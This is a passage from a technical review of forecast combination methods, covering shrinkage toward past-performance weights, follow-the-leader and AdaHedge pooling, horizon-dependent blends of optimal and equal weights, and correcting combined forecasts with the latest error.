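Su and colleagues use those weights as a shrinkage target. In the simplest version of their rule, the forecaster chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and minimise

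sum over i of w(i)² (f(i) − f̄)² + λ × sum over i of (w(i) − s(i))²,

where f(i) is today's forecast from member i, f̄ is the simple average and s(i) is the weight that i's past errors suggest. The first sum takes weight away from forecasts far from the consensus. The second pulls the weights toward past performance, where ridge regression would pull them toward zero.

Suppose three forecasters predict growth of 1.8%, 2.0% and 2.5%, and the weights based on their records are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With λ = 0, the rule gives the middle forecast a weight of 0.85 and predicts 2.01%. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.24, 0.42 and 0.33, and the prediction is 2.12%. With a very large λ, the rule uses the record-based weights and predicts 2.26%. The published results average six versions of the rule, which differ in how they measure distance from s(i) and whether they take the logarithm of the first sum.

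The derivation of the first sum assumes that today's forecasts are independent draws from one distribution, but under that assumption equal weights would give the lowest variance. The rule departs from equal weights because it estimates each forecaster's variance from a single number, the distance from today's average. In practice, this is a soft form of trimming, which can still be useful when a few forecasts are far off.

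On the Walmart data, the rule beat the simple average in every pool, by 2.3% with five teams and 6.2% with 50. It also relied more on past performance as the pool grew. The differences are statistically significant, but the test covers a single week, and many of the 154 series are totals of the same sales. The pools also contain the highest-ranked teams on the competition's final leaderboard, which was based on the same 28 days. Choosing teams this way excluded the worst forecasts, which probably helped the simple average.

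Su and colleagues also tried two methods that shrink estimated weights toward equality, including Diebold and Pauly's. Both did worse than the weights based on past errors.

### Forecasts that resemble one another

When forecasts are much alike, even a very well-trained combination rule can improve accuracy only slightly. In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) trained a neural network on simulated series, each a mixture of an ARIMA series (the type Box-Jenkins models describe) and an exponential smoothing series. The same random shocks drove both parts, and the mixing weight was drawn at random between 0 and 1. The network learned to forecast the mixture directly, without fitting two models and then weighting them.

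They also trained one network on pure ARIMA series and another on pure exponential smoothing series, and averaged the two networks' forecasts with equal weights. On six collections of real series, the combining network had a lower error than this average for 48% to 59% of the series. In the two collections from the M4 competition, which hold tens of thousands of series, the figures were 50.7% and 50.3%. Across the six collections, the combining network had a lower error than the ARIMA network for 49% to 62% of the series, and a lower error than the exponential smoothing network for 44% to 58%.

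Montero-Manso and Scharth see this as support for the standard explanation of the forecast combination puzzle, that the gains from unequal weights are small relative to the difficulty of estimating them. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of small gains from that of estimation difficulty, because the network had as many simulated examples as it needed but still had to infer the mixture in each real series from a short history. The share of wins also does not show how large the gains and losses were.

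Feng and colleagues treat the similarity of forecast errors as evidence for equal weights. At short horizons, the largest eigenvalue of their error covariance matrix is close to the value it would have if the matrix had all-positive entries and met the eigenvector condition for equal weights, so they conclude that the condition nearly holds.

But almost any pool with highly correlated errors would pass this check. Take the earlier pair of forecasts with error variances of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.95. The pair passes because the largest eigenvalue, 2.44, is close to the comparison value of 2.41 (the sum of all entries divided by N), even though the optimal weights are 1.95 and −0.95 and the simple average has an error variance 43% above the minimum. Comparing out-of-sample accuracy is a more direct test, and at one month equal weights beat the optimal weights by a wide margin.

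### Forecasts of very unequal accuracy

Estimated weights gained the most in the pools of random networks. *From Many Models, One* uses rules that give weight according to each model's total squared error so far. Follow-the-leader puts all the weight on the model with the smallest total. The other main rule, AdaHedge, gives model i a weight proportional to

exp(−η × total past loss of model i),

and adjusts η as the data come in. A large η gives nearly the same weights as follow-the-leader, and a small one gives nearly equal weights.

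The table shows the MSFE relative to that of a forecast equal to past average growth, for the most accurate of four network designs. Each pool has 1,000 networks. The autoregression had a relative MSFE of 0.758.

| What differs between the networks | Simple average | Weights from recent errors | Follow-the-leader | AdaHedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections only | 0.730 | 0.727 | 0.587 | 0.590 |
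| Also the length of memory | 0.761 | 0.745 | 0.484 | 0.527 |
| Also the ridge penalty | 0.785 | 0.749 | 0.470 | 0.490 |
| Memory and ridge penalty | 0.832 | 0.802 | 0.465 | 0.484 |

As the pool became more varied, the simple average got worse and follow-the-leader got better. About a fifth of the networks in the last two pools had a ridge penalty so heavy that their forecasts were close to zero. The simple average includes these networks, while follow-the-leader can leave them out. Weighting forecasts in inverse proportion to their recent squared error helped little, because it still spread most of the weight across the whole pool.

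Across all 16 pools, AdaHedge beat the simple average every time and follow-the-leader did so in 14. With 1,000 forecasts and at most 48 outcomes, a combination regression would have been hopeless. These rules work because they only try to find the best member, the aim that Qian and colleagues call combining for adaptation. For losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and independent over time, the researchers prove that follow-the-leader's expected total loss exceeds the best model's by at most

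2 + (2 ln N + 4)/Δ²,

where Δ is the gap in expected loss between the best model and the runner-up. Raising N from 20 to 1,000 increases the second term by only 78%. A small gap matters far more, since halving Δ multiplies that term by four. In a pool of near-identical forecasts the bound is therefore useless, though choosing the wrong one then costs little in each period.

These results seem to contradict Stock and Watson, whose best rules reacted least to recent performance. But follow-the-leader and AdaHedge use the whole record, so a single recent quarter matters less as the record grows, and these pools deliberately include bad models. The evidence is also narrower, since all 16 comparisons use the same 48 quarters of one country's GDP growth. In the European Central Bank survey, too, the best rules followed a few forecasters with good recent records, but none of the gains was statistically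 significant.

### Horizon and predictability

Feng and colleagues compared several rules with their own blend of optimal and equal weights, which takes the share s of equal weights from a later stretch of past forecasts. The formula for s, given earlier, comes from an identity for weights that sum to one:

The MSFE of a combined forecast equals the weighted average of its members' MSFEs minus a sum over pairs of forecasts, where each pair contributes the product of its two weights times the average squared difference between the two forecasts.

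The first part measures accuracy and the second measures diversity. For the airline forecasts of 1953, the average of the two MSFEs is 192 and the average squared difference is about 168. Equal weights give an MSFE of 192 − 0.25 × 168 = 150, as before. Substituting the blended weights gives a quadratic in s, so we can find the best share without a grid search.

Feng and colleagues used the 132 months from 1996 to 2006 to estimate the first weights. They divided these months between the two stretches in eight ways, with 6 to 48 months for the first estimate of the optimal weights. The table shows the percentage by which each rule's MSFE from 2007 to 2019 was below that of the past average premium, so a negative number means the rule did worse. Where results depend on the split, the table shows the median of the eight.

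| Rule | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend of optimal and equal weights | 1.1 | 3.1 | −1.0 | 19.3 | 35.4 |
| Simple average | −0.3 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 16.8 | 35.5 |
| Optimal weights, all 132 months | −19.8 | −25.9 | 1.7 | 42.3 | 65.9 |
| LASSO | −5.1 | −4.6 | −3.8 | 13.1 | −17.2 |
| Ridge | −3.1 | −9.0 | −5.6 | 2.6 | −28.3 |
| Elastic net | −5.3 | −3.6 | −1.8 | 16.1 | −12.1 |
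| One principal component | −2.6 | −1.4 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 36.5 |
| Three principal components | −8.2 | −8.6 | −9.3 | −0.5 | 35.0 |
| Weights from past errors, older ones discounted | −0.3 | 5.0 | 13.0 | 32.9 | 56.6 |

One month ahead, the blend was the only rule in the table with a positive median. Its gain ranged from 0.8% to 5.4% across the splits. Feng and colleagues describe the improvements as statistically significant, but their test of the one-month forecasts against the past average gives p-values between 0.06 and 0.25. Six months ahead, the blend did worse than the past average in four of the eight splits, by 28% in one of them.

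Weights based on discounted past errors, which ignore correlations, were the best rule in the table at three and six months. At 12 and 24 months they came second, clearly behind optimal weights.

The penalised regressions performed poorly with short histories. Ridge's one-month error in combining 13 forecasts was 10.5% above the benchmark when it started from six months of data, and 0.1% below it when it started from 48 months. This study computes its principal components from the 13 predictors rather than from the forecasts, so it does not directly test PCA(K) as a pooling rule.

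The long-horizon gains need some caution because the test period contains only six separate 24-month periods. When Feng and colleagues extended the data to December 2024, the blend still led one month ahead, but the gains were noticeably smaller overall.

The results fit Elliott's argument that weights matter more when outcomes are easier to predict. Monthly returns mostly reflect unforeseeable shocks that all 13 forecasts miss. Over longer periods, more of these shocks average out, so the forecasts' own errors make up more of the total error.

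Macroeconomic surveys show the same relationship with the horizons reversed, because next quarter's growth is harder to predict than this quarter's. Su and colleagues tested their rule on the United States Survey of Professional Forecasters from the first quarter of 2000 to the second quarter of 2025, using the previous 16 quarters as history. The table gives RMSEs, scaled as for Walmart.

| Outcome | Quarter | Simple average | Weights from past errors | Su and colleagues' rule | Reduction from simple average |
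|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of nominal GDP | Current | 0.600 | 0.623 | 0.566 | 5.7% |
| | Next | 1.597 | 1.584 | 1.541 | 3.5% |
| Change in unemployment rate | Current | 0.814 | 0.963 | 0.751 | 7.7% |
| | Next | 2.713 | 2.578 | 2.574 | 5.1% |
| Consumer price inflation | Current | 0.761 | 0.797 | 0.715 | 6.0% |
| | Next | 1.197 | 1.205 | 1.194 | 0.3% |

The gain over the simple average was smaller one quarter ahead for all three outcomes. The test includes 2020, when the unemployment rate rose by about nine points in one quarter. That quarter probably accounts for much of the squared error in the unemployment forecasts, so the 5.1% may depend largely on a few forecasts made around that time.

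A more accurate forecast is not always worth more to an investor. Feng and colleagues calculated how much an investor with moderate risk aversion would pay each year to use each forecast instead of the past average. For forecasts three months ahead, combining with optimal weights gave a squared error 26% higher than the past average did. The investor would still pay 8.7% a year for that combination, compared with 3.9% for a simple average of the forecasts. Such an investor benefits from a forecast that gets the direction of large moves right, even if it exaggerates their size.

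### Changing conditions

If forecasters' relative accuracy changes, their past errors are less useful for predicting future ones. In the American survey, where participants also come and go, weights based on past errors did worse than the simple average in four of the six rows above. Such weights beat the simple average on the Walmart data, which had a fixed set of teams and only four weeks of forecasts.

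Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the best share of equal weights in a combined forecast can change over time. In one of their configurations, that share was above 0.9 in 66% of months for forecasts one month ahead. It fell after early 2015 and returned quickly toward one when stock prices became more volatile in 2018. A forecaster using a fixed share would have missed both changes. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a single episode.

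A different response is to leave the weights alone and correct the combined forecast. Liu and Vasnev observed that the errors of the 1953 airline average have a correlation of about 0.54 from one month to the next. They therefore add half of the latest error (outcome minus forecast) to the next forecast. The March average was 21 too low, so they raise the April forecast by 10.5, which reduces its error from 20 to 9.5.

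Over the year, the correction lowered the MSFE of the average by 31%, from 150 to 103. Averaging the two forecasts had improved on the better one by only 20%.

The size of the gain follows from the correlation. Write e(t) for the combined error and γ for the fraction added. The corrected error is e(t + 1) − γe(t). If the variance of the errors is constant and consecutive errors have a correlation of r, the MSFE changes by a factor of

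1 + γ² − 2γr.

With γ = 0.5 and r = 0.54, the factor is 0.71, close to the observed 0.69. Adding half the last error lowers the MSFE whenever r is above 0.25, but raises it by 25% if the errors are uncorrelated. The best choice is γ = r, which gives a factor of 1 − r². The forecaster can estimate r from past combined errors, which means estimating only one coefficient, whatever the size of the pool.

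Liu and Vasnev then tested the correction on the American survey, with separate results for the years before and after 2000, the financial crisis and the pandemic. Adding about half the last error to the simple average was a reliable starting point and often improved accuracy materially. As the formula implies, the benefit faded quickly when the latest known error was older, and it was largely gone four quarters ahead. If the correlation of 0.54 decays at a constant rate, it is only 0.085 after four quarters, and even the best correction then lowers the MSFE by less than 1%.

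The correction also made poor combinations with estimated optimal weights competitive. This is possible because, as Liu and Vasnev prove, adding the exact expected error, given everything known at the time, would turn any starting combination into the same best possible forecast, whatever its weights. Real corrections are only approximate, so the starting combination still matters.

One regression can also estimate both the weights and the correction. For forecasts one period ahead, the forecaster regresses y(t + 1) − γy(t) on the differences f(i,t + 1) − γf(i,t), choosing γ together with weights that sum to one. When errors are correlated over time, this uses the data more efficiently than ordinary least squares, but the forecaster still has to estimate N weights.

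The correction requires the forecaster to know the latest error before making the next forecast. The American survey goes out after the first official figures for the previous quarter, so the forecaster knows that error when forecasting the current quarter. This is not true of the year-ahead European forecasts in Shin's experiment, where a similar correction probably used outcomes that were not yet public. Another option is to correct each participant's forecasts before combining them, but that requires a separate coefficient for every forecaster, and many have short records.
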